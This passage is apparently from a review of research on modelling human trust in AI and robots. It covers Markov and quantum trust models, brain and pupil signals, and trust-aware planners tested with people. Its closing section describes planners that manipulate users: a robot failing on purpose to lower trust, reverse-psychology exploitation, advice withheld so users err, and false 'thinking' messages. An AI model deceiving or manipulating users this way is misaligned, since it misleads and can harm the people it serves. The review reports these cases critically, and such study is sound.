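| Good and bad news have different effects | 40% |
| Ratings move only part of the way towards the belief | 16% |
| All evidence gets the same reduced or increased weight | 8% |
| As above, but older evidence also fades | 4% |
| Ratings are rounded | 4% |

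A success rate of 4 per cent is one series out of 25. The researchers' full list had 18 models, so picking one at random would be right about 6 per cent of the time. A second criterion, which penalised extra parameters differently, gave similar results. With so few simulations, even the 60 per cent figure could easily be off by 15 or 20 points.

The rules are hard to tell apart partly because different rules can produce the same ratings. Ratings stay flat if a person never updates, gives the evidence no weight, or has a threshold for changing a rating that none of the ten outcomes reaches. Ten outcomes may also not include the sequence that would separate two rules, such as a run of errors after a long run of successes.

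The confusion matters because these people could behave differently later. Suppose two users have both left their rating at 80 through several errors. One still believes the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, while the other's belief has slipped to 76 per cent, which they round up to 80. After the next error, the second user might suddenly drop their rating to 70 and stop relying on the AI, while the first carries on as before. A system that had picked the wrong rule for either user would mispredict what they did next, even though its model had fitted their past ratings perfectly.

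Short records can still support conclusions about groups, such as how often ratings stay flat. Li and colleagues fit one model to everyone, which requires less data from each person but assumes that everyone's trust changes by the same rules, apart from the differences that the model's inputs capture. Identifying a separate rule for each user would require much longer records, or experiments that present sequences for which the candidate rules make different predictions.

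### Brain and pupil signals

Physiological signals could avoid some of these problems, since they don't depend on how people use a slider and a system could record them without interrupting the user. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of trust in 28 people who used three music recommenders. Before each ten-second excerpt, the recommender predicted whether the person would like it. The three recommenders were right 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. Participants rated every excerpt and, after every tenth one, their trust in the recommender. The researchers recorded scalp electrical activity (EEG) and pupil size throughout.

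Participants reported more trust in the more accurate recommenders, with the 80 per cent one trusted most and the 20 per cent one least, and these differences were already present at the first rating. Theta power over the front of the head, the strength of slow brain waves at 4 to 8 cycles a second, followed a different order. While the prediction was on the screen, theta power was highest for the 50 per cent recommender, slightly lower for the 20 per cent one and lowest for the 80 per cent one. The 50 and 20 per cent recommenders did not differ significantly from each other, but each differed significantly from the 80 per cent one.

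If theta power measured trust, it should have been most extreme for the recommender that people trusted least. Cheung and colleagues suggest that it reflects the mental control people need when they are uncertain. The 50 per cent recommender was the least informative of the three, because its predictions were no better than a coin toss. The 20 per cent recommender was informative to anyone who reversed its predictions, and participants seem to have learned to do so. A learning model fitted to their ratings implied that, with this recommender, they expected to enjoy an excerpt about half a point more on a nine-point scale after "you will dislike" than after "you will like". People can therefore use a source while giving it a low trust rating, so neither a brain signal nor a measure of reliance will necessarily match that rating.

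Pupil size wasn't a simple measure of trust either. It didn't differ between recommenders while the prediction was on the screen. While the music played, it depended on the combination of the recommender's accuracy, its prediction and whether the person liked the song. The researchers interpret this pattern as a response to surprise.

The experiment manipulated trust only by varying the AI's accuracy, so any signal that responds to accuracy, uncertainty or surprise could look like a signal of trust. To separate them, an experiment would have to change trust while keeping the AI's record the same, for example by telling people different things about who built it or what it was for. Cheung and colleagues also drew their conclusions from trials pooled across all participants. They distinguish this from decoding, which means classifying a person's trust from the signals on a single trial. A system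 that adapts to its user would need decoding.

### Whether trust has a value before anyone asks

All these checks assume that the user has a definite level of trust. In a hidden Markov model, the user is at one level at every moment, and only the observer is uncertain about which. Researchers in quantum cognition, who use the mathematics of quantum theory to describe judgements without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer, reject this assumption. They argue that a judgement may have no definite value until someone asks for it, and that asking partly creates the answer.

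*A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions* (Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to how reliable people think an AI is. The model gives each of five reliability levels an amplitude, whose squared size is the probability that the person will report that level. Between questions, the amplitudes spread across the levels like a wave. They can reinforce or cancel each other, unlike probabilities in a Markov chain. When the person answers, the wave collapses to the level they report.

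If the objection is right, the user would have no true trust level, so an estimate of 0.3 for the high level would not describe an observer's uncertainty about it. Giving a rating would also change the hidden state, so the rating would be a poor check on what that state was just before.

The main behavioural evidence comes from Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*. They showed 192 people 21 images that an AI had supposedly labelled. In half the conditions, participants had to agree or disagree with the AI's label, and in the other half they only had to acknowledge it. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to delegate the decision to the AI in future. People who had first agreed or disagreed gave higher ratings.

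Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60 per cent of people who are asked for a judgement agree with the label. If 70 per cent of those who agree delegate, and 20 per cent of those who disagree do, the overall share who delegate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. By the law of total probability, half of the people who are not asked should delegate too, if they silently agree or disagree in the same proportions and delegate at the same rates. Humr and Canan found that the shares differed between people who were asked and people who were not for most of the seven time limits they tested. They argue that people who are not asked have no definite judgement.

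A model with definite states can accommodate this result by letting the question change the state. In a POMDP, asking is an action, so the transition probabilities can differ between users who have just answered a question and users who have not. Someone who has publicly agreed with an AI may well come to think better of it. The law of total probability still holds within each group, but it links the two groups only if asking makes no difference. The experiment is therefore evidence against that assumption, not against definite states.

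The size of the effect also depends on the cut-off the researchers chose. They counted a rating of 75 or more as a decision to delegate, and found larger violations with cut-offs of 50 or 60. The decision was also hypothetical, because nothing later in the experiment depended on it.

Asking about trust doesn't always change behaviour much. Srinivasan and Thomason compared participants who rated their trust after every problem with others who never did. The switch rate was 48.6 per cent with ratings and 49.9 per cent without, and over-reliance was 34.8 and 37.2 per cent respectively. The study could have missed a small effect. Both groups also gave a first answer before seeing the AI's, so the comparison tests only the effect of asking about trust. Still, it suggests that researchers can collect regular ratings without changing reliance much, at least on science questions with immediate feedback.

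Quantum models might nevertheless be worth using if they predicted better. Roeder and colleagues report that theirs predicted reliability ratings better than a Markov model did, but only seven people took part. The quantum model also had an extra parameter that linked the highest level directly to the lowest, while the Markov model could move only between neighbouring levels. Li and colleagues' hidden Markov model would have been a fairer comparison, because it allows a jump from high trust to low without quantum mathematics.

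*Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (van der Meer, Hoyte and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study by some of the same researchers. In it, 34 people judged whether photographs of faces were real or fake. After each judgement, they saw the verdict of a supposed AI, which the researchers had set to agree with the participant 75 per cent of the time. Participants rated the AI's reliability after each of 20 blocks of 28 photographs. The study used a quantum-like model and did not include a Markov model. Agreement pushed the model's wave towards higher reliability, and disagreement pushed it towards lower. The model came within 3 to 6 points of participants' ratings on average, on a 100-point scale.

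That is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose four parameters for each person to fit the same 20 ratings and reset the model to the person's own answer after every block. Predicting that each rating will equal the last one might also come close for many people. Van der Meer and colleagues themselves say it is debatable whether any collapse takes place.

On a more modest reading, the levels of the hidden state stand for a disposition, meaning how likely the person is to accept advice or give a certain rating if the occasion arises. A user can be disposed to follow an AI without having formed a view of it. The objection doesn't apply to this reading, since a hidden Markov model can then forecast reliance whether or not people have a definite level of trust between questions. But Lee and See's definition of trust requires an attitude as well as a disposition to accept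 advice, and a model fitted only to decisions can't show that the user has that attitude.

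## Whether acting on inferred trust improves decisions

A trust estimate that measures something other than trust might still be useful if people decide better with a system that uses it than with one that doesn't. Three research groups have tested such systems with people. Two built robots that act on their own unless a person steps in, and both robots beat their baselines. The third built an advisor that adapts how much information it shows, but it did not clearly beat a fixed display.

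### From a trust estimate to an action

For each possible action, a POMDP adds the reward expected now to the value of the situation expected afterwards. If V(b) is the value of belief state b, then

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

where b′ is the updated belief after action a and behaviour o. An action can be worth taking because it pays now, because it moves trust in a useful direction, or because the user's response will reveal how much they trust the system.

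Mangalindan and colleagues' grocery-shelf robot is a small example. In the fitted model, supervisors let the robot try a hard object with probability 0.94 if their trust was high and 0.43 if it was low. The robot succeeds three times in four, gaining 3 points for a success and losing 4 for a failure, so an attempt that goes ahead earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. The robot earns 0 if the supervisor stops it and 1 if it asks for help. If the probability of high trust is b, trying earns 1.25 × (0.43 + 0.51b) points on average, which is more than asking for help earns when b is above 0.725.

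That calculation considers only the current object. The researchers' full solution, which also includes the effect on later trust, has the robot try hard objects when b is above about 0.73. So in this task the robot needed an estimate of trust, but planning ahead hardly changed what it did.

Finding an exact solution takes a lot of computation when there are many actions and observations, so Akash and colleagues use an approximation called Q-MDP. It calculates the value of each action at each trust level as if trust were visible, then averages these values, weighted by the estimated probability of each trust level. Q-MDP assumes that trust will become visible after the next step, so it never chooses an action just to learn more about the user.

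### What the reward counts as success

A system that earns a reward whenever the user accepts its advice will try to raise trust, even if the advice is often wrong. Akash and colleagues reward good decisions instead. In their armour task, the reward is minus the number of seconds that the participant's choice costs. With a robot that is right 70 per cent of the time, the average costs are:

| Robot recommends | Participant follows | Participant rejects |
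|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 17 seconds |

For a planner that minimises these losses, high trust is better when the robot recommends heavy armour, and low trust is better when it recommends light armour. For a planner rewarded for compliance, high trust would be better in both cases, and participants would lose two seconds each time they followed a light-armour recommendation.

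Even with the better reward, the planner doesn't learn to help people tell good advice from bad. In the fitted model, agreement depends only on trust, so a participant with high trust is as likely to follow a faulty recommendation as a correct one. The planner can't represent someone who looks at the thermal images and rejects only the faulty advice. Planning for appropriate reliance requires an observation model in which the user's response can depend on whether the advice is right.

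*Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems*, by Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, proposes a reward that comes closer to this. Their robot advises people playing Mastermind, a game of cracking a colour code. It would be rewarded for how much more progress users make with its advice than they would have made alone, minus a penalty for the mental effort of evaluating that advice. The robot would track the user's ability as well as their trust. The researchers have collected pilot data from 36 people but have not yet tested the adaptive robot.

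### Building trust on easy objects

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave a robot arm the job of clearing three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm reached for something, the person could leave it alone or step in and move the object themselves. The team's points depended on the object:

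| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To build the model, the researchers showed videos of the robot to 222 people online, who decided whether to step in and rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each object. Trust changes according to

θₜ₊₁ ~ N(αₑθₜ + βₑ, σₑ)

which is a normal distribution with mean αₑθₜ + βₑ and standard deviation σₑ. Here θ is trust, and e is what just happened, such as a success with a bottle or a failure with the glass. Each kind of event has its own α, β and σ. The model treats ratings as noisy measurements of θ. Because α multiplies present trust, the same event can have different effects at different levels. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a failure has α = 0.6 and β = 0.6. Trust of 6 would then fall to 4.2 on average, while trust of 3 would fall only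 to 2.4. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in their data, with failures costing more trust when trust was high.

A second part of the model links trust to behaviour. Trust determines the person's belief p that the robot will succeed with a given object, and the chance that they leave the robot alone is

S(p × reward for success + (1 − p) × reward for failure), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If p falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the chance that a person leaves the robot alone with the glass drops from 86 to 14 per cent. With a bottle, it drops only from 71 to 65 per cent. A robot that people don't yet trust should therefore start with the bottles, where low trust has little effect on whether people leave it alone and each success builds trust.

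The evidence that trust improved the model's predictions is thin. Chen and colleagues compared the model with a version in which p stays fixed for each object. The log-likelihood was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without, a gain of about 3, but the version with trust has at least three more parameters. Under the information criterion that Li and colleagues used to choose their number of trust levels, three extra parameters would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 10 for a data set of this size.

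The tests with people were more encouraging. The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and the glass last. The baseline robot ignored trust and started with the most valuable object, the glass. Each participant worked with only one of the two:

| | Online videos | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants (trust-aware, baseline) | 101, 100 | 10, 10 |
| Reduction in stepping in, can | 54% | 100% |
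| Reduction in stepping in, glass | 31% | 71% |
| Test of difference in team score | p = 0.006 | p = 0.004 |

The published test statistics imply that teams with the trust-aware robot scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher online and 1.5 higher with the real robot. The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 20 people.

These results are stronger evidence for the benefit of the order in which the robot moved the objects than for the benefit of estimating trust. A robot with a fixed rule to start with low-risk objects might have done equally well, but the comparison didn't include one. Average reported trust developed similarly in the two groups, with no significant difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes affect trust more than later ones, and that the baseline robot's early success with the glass, when people allowed it, therefore made up for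 the times they stepped in.

The robot in these tests also never failed, so stepping in was always a mistake and more trust was always better. The experiments therefore can't show whether the planner would protect people who trust a robot too much.

### Adjusting how much an advisor shows

Akash and colleagues tested their planner on the problem of too much trust as well as too little. Their robot could choose low, medium or high transparency for each building, depending on its estimates of trust and workload. The total reward was

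R = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

Both rewards are measured in seconds, so ζ = 0.50 gives a second lost through a bad choice of armour the same weight as a second spent thinking. The researchers also tried ζ = 0.91 and ζ = 0.95, which weight a second lost through a bad choice about 10 and 19 times as heavily as a second spent thinking. At ζ = 0.50, the planner never chose high transparency because it slowed people down. At the higher values, it showed the thermal images when it was nearly certain that trust was high.

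In the first of two experiments, 100 people each completed one mission with the ζ = 0.50 policy, one with the ζ = 0.95 policy and one with fixed high transparency. In the second, 97 people completed missions with the ζ = 0.91 policy, fixed medium transparency and fixed high transparency. The comparison also included the earlier missions with fixed transparency.

Fixed high transparency led to the best decisions but also to slow responses. The adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. The ζ = 0.91 policy led to better decisions but slower responses than fixed medium transparency. Akash and colleagues conclude that a designer can use ζ to balance decision quality against speed.

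A robot that chose high or low transparency at random for each building would probably also have fallen between the two. To show that the trust estimate helped, an adaptive policy would have to produce better decisions than a random mixture with the same average response time. Total time per mission would be another natural test, since participants' goal was to search the buildings as fast as possible. The researchers analysed decisions and response times separately and reported neither comparison.

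The planner was also at a disadvantage because its model came from missions with constant transparency, whereas the adaptive policies sometimes changed transparency from one building to the next. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that these changes may themselves have affected trust and workload.

### Asking for help when trust is low

When trust was low, Mangalindan and colleagues' robot could ask the supervisor to pick up the object by remote control. The researchers fitted the model to data from 33 people, then tested two versions of the robot with 18 others, who each worked with both in random order. Each version handled 20 easy objects and 20 hard ones. The trust-aware robot never asked for help with easy objects, and asked for help with hard ones unless the probability of high trust was above 0.73. The baseline robot never asked for help.

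The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the baseline (p = 0.0007). People also trusted the trust-aware robot more afterwards, giving it an average rating of 50.7, compared with 44.9 for the baseline (p = 0.034). Their average trust rating before the experiment was 44.

The baseline only narrowly favoured attempting hard objects over asking for help. In the earlier data, supervisors stepped in on 18.5 per cent of the hard objects that the robot tried to pick up, so an attempt was worth 1.02 points on average, compared with 1 point for asking. If they had stepped in slightly more than 20 per cent of the time, the best policy without a trust estimate would have been to ask for help with every hard object. By the researchers' figures, that policy would score about 76 points on average, which would close nearly half of the gap between 69 and 84.

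Some of the remaining lead may be luck. The model's expected score is at most 81, even if the supervisor never steps in. A median of 84 suggests that the robot succeeded more often than expected, or that supervisors stepped in at the right moments, which the model doesn't allow for.

The experiment provides some evidence about what the robot was estimating. The people whose data were used to fit the model also rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each shelf, but the researchers did not use these ratings in the fitting. The median estimated probability of high trust rose with the ratings. However, nobody gave a rating below 3, and the estimates varied widely at middling ratings, so the comparison provides little evidence about the low trust that the robot was supposed to detect. The model's estimates are also least certain when trust is low. The estimated chance that asking for help with a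 hard object restores trust is 0.13, with a standard error of 0.17.

### Withholding advice to keep users engaged

Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulate an AI that sometimes withholds advice because users who get too much of it stop paying attention. Their example is a car that warns its driver about collisions every time they park in their own garage. The hidden state is engagement, θ, the probability that the user pays attention to the advice and follows it. Engagement differs from trust in Lee and See's sense, since a user can think an advisor reliable and still ignore it.

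Each case is either familiar or unfamiliar. In the main settings, users on their own are always right about familiar cases and right about 30 per cent of unfamiliar ones. The AI is never wrong, so a user who follows its advice is always right. Engagement changes after each case:

- If the user gets advice but would have been right anyway, θ falls to θ(1 − η).
- If the advice prevents a mistake, or the user makes a mistake with or without advice, θ rises to θ + (1 − θ)η.
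- If the user is right without advice, θ stays the same.

With η = 0.3, 20 pieces of unnecessary advice in a row reduce engagement from 1 to less than 0.001. The user then almost certainly ignores the advice on the next unfamiliar case. A mistake raises engagement to 0.3, and a second raises it to 0.51, so constant advice harms decisions mainly in the first few unfamiliar cases after a run of familiar ones.

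Steyvers and Mayer illustrate this with a run of 100 cases that switches between familiar and unfamiliar every 20. Users were right 91 per cent of the time with the planned policy, 85 per cent with constant advice and 77 per cent with none. The researchers then let cases switch at random and varied one setting at a time:

| Setting | Planned advice | Constant advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
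| Main settings | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| Engagement changes slowly (η = 0.1) | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| Users right about 70% of unfamiliar cases | 89.4% | 88.9% | 85.0% |
| Users right about 90% of familiar cases | 82.5% | 80.6% | 60.1% |
| Users right about 80% of familiar cases | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |
| Next case equally likely to be either kind | 77.1% | 76.9% | 65.3% |

The gain over constant advice is 3 percentage points in the main settings and disappears when users need help even with familiar cases. In most settings, the planner gives advice about half the time, apparently only on the unfamiliar cases. Because the AI can observe which cases are unfamiliar, a fixed rule to advise only on those might do equally well without estimating engagement.

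The simulation used no human data, so the benefit depends on whether people's attention follows these rules. The simulated users also know what they would have decided without advice, which real users may not. Because the AI is never wrong, more engagement can only help. If the AI made mistakes, a policy that kept users highly engaged could increase over-reliance. Herse and colleagues' simulated robot did make mistakes, but their adaptive policy has not been tested with real users either.

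### Interventions based on reported trust

Srinivasan and Thomason also used their science questions and diagnoses to test several ways of responding to high or low trust. They gave the AI each participant's latest trust rating, so it didn't need to infer trust. The AI changed its behaviour if this rating was below 5 or above 8 out of 10. Each version of the AI was used by 30 participants for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

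At low trust, the AI gave reasons for its answer. At high trust, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. The researchers also tried delays that gave people no new information. These were the effects at the moments when each intervention applied, counting only cases in which the participant had first disagreed with the AI:

| Intervention | When | Effect compared with no intervention |
|---|---|---|
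| Reasons for the AI's answer | Trust below 5 | Under-reliance down 13–31%, accuracy up 10–19% |
| Reasons against the AI's answer | Trust above 8 | Over-reliance down 10–23%, accuracy up 8–20% |
| Message that the AI is thinking, for 10 seconds | Trust below 5 | No clear benefit |
| Forced pause of 10 seconds before the final answer | Trust above 8 | Less inappropriate reliance, higher accuracy |

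The ranges cover the science questions with a well-calibrated AI, the same questions with an overconfident AI, and the diagnoses. The researchers tested the delays only on science questions with the well-calibrated AI. Giving reasons for the AI's answer on every case helped less than giving them only when trust was low, and it made the doctors' final decisions worse.

Most of these experiments used a simulated AI whose accuracy the researchers controlled, but in one test LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open-weight language model, advised people on science questions. Thirty participants received its ordinary advice, and another 30 received explanations chosen according to their trust. When trust was very low or very high, accuracy was 58.4 per cent with ordinary advice and 67.8 per cent with the adaptive explanations. The group given adaptive explanations also had less under-reliance at low trust (44.4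 per cent, compared with 65.1 per cent) and less over-reliance at high trust (42.4 per cent, compared with 56.4 per cent).

The differences are sizeable, but the comparison isn't fully randomised. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random but compared only the moments when trust was low or high, and an intervention can change which moments those are. For example, if a good explanation restores someone's trust, their later cases drop out of the low-trust comparison, while those of similar people who got no explanation stay in. Some people also contributed many more of these moments than others. Per-person averages showed similar trends but often included fewer than ten people.

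It is also unclear how much the timing mattered. A comparison with an AI that gave the same number of explanations at random moments would separate the benefit of good timing from the benefit of not giving too many.

None of these experiments shows that acting on inferred trust improves decisions, because the AI always had the participant's own trust rating. The researchers' estimators were poor at detecting high or low trust, so an AI that relied on them would often give the wrong kind of explanation or fail to intervene when it should. For now, designers who want to use these interventions would do better to have the system ask users how much they trust it, at least occasionally.

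### Manipulation through a trust model

A system that models how its actions affect trust can also use that model in ways users would object to. Chen and colleagues found an example when they changed the table-clearing task in a simulation. They gave the robot a 90 per cent chance of breaking the glass, let it fail on purpose with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points.

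The best policy was to reach for the can first, to see whether the person stepped in. If they did, their trust was probably low already, and the robot went on to the glass. If they didn't, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would trust it less and step in when it reached for the glass.

If the person leaves the glass to the robot, the expected result is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points. Failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that the person leaves the glass to the robot by more than 12 percentage points. With the original reward of 1 point per bottle, it would have to lower that chance by 38 percentage points.

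Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a policy that tried to maximise trust. The difference is statistically significant because there were so many runs, but it is only about 0.06 standard deviations. No human participant worked with a robot that failed on purpose.

Chen and colleagues present the deliberate failures as a way to bring trust into line with what the robot can do. They note that a human teammate could warn the other person about the glass, but their robot arm cannot speak. This defence doesn't apply to an AI advisor, which can say that it is unreliable on a certain kind of case. Even the robot could honestly signal that it might fail by asking for help, as Mangalindan and colleagues' robot does. The deliberate failure instead misleads the person about how well the robot handles bottles in order to make their belief about how well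 it handles the glass more accurate.

The deception also works only while people don't suspect it. The model assumes that people won't expect the robot to deceive them and will take each failure as a sign of its ability. Someone who discovered the deception might lose trust in ways the model doesn't predict.

Assumptions about how distrustful people behave can also lead a robot to manipulate them. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) compares two such assumptions in simulation. In the disuse model, people with low trust ignore the robot's advice. In the reverse psychology model, they do the opposite. Under the second model, the robot deliberately lowered the person's trust to exploit this response. Adding a reward for gaining trust corrected this without significantly reducing the team's performance.

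In the armour model, participants at the low trust level almost never agree with the robot, so a planner that controlled both the transparency and the recommendation could use reverse psychology, recommending light armour to get a distrustful user to wear heavy armour. Akash and colleagues' planner couldn't do this because it controlled only the transparency. Limiting which actions a planner can choose is therefore in itself a safeguard against this.

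A recent driving study makes the conflict between influence and trust explicit. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, built a controller for a car that repeatedly merges in front of the same human driver. If the car is predictably cautious, drivers learn that they needn't let it in. A weight β sets how far the controller tries to keep the driver guessing (β = 1) or to be predictable (β = 0), with safety as a separate constraint. In a simulator, 30 people drove 20 rounds against each of three versions:

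| Version | Median trust (1–7) | Median comfort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5 | 5 |
| Switches between the two | 3 | 4 |
| Keeps the driver guessing | 2 | 2 |

The switching version of the car got drivers to give way about as well as the version that was always unpredictable, and drivers trusted it more. The car was competing with these drivers for space on the road, so it wasn't advising them. But the same planning method produced all three versions, and the weight it gave to influencing drivers determined how much they trusted the car.

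Milder forms of the problem arise with advisors. In Steyvers and Mayer's simulation, when users get 90 per cent of familiar cases right, the planner still seems to give no advice on them. It lets users make mistakes it could have prevented, so that they will listen later. A patient harmed by one of those mistakes might not accept that reason.

Srinivasan and Thomason's simulated AI raises a question of honesty. The researchers had GPT-4o write a convincing argument for every possible answer, even for answers the model would not have chosen itself, and showed participants the argument for whichever answer the AI gave. Participants also saw a message that the AI was thinking, which was false because no extra reasoning took place. The test with LLaMA avoided the problem with the arguments by using reasoning that the model had produced while working out its answer.

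Srinivasan and Thomason say that their interventions are meant to help people notice when trust is interfering with their reasoning. They oppose using trust models to misrepresent what an AI believes, and recommend telling users that the AI is modelling their trust. They did not test how this disclosure would change the results, but it would probably affect some interventions much more than others. A doctor who knows why the AI is giving reasons to doubt a diagnosis can still use those reasons. But if a robot announced that it was about to drop a bottle on purpose, the drop would give people no reason to doubt its skill.
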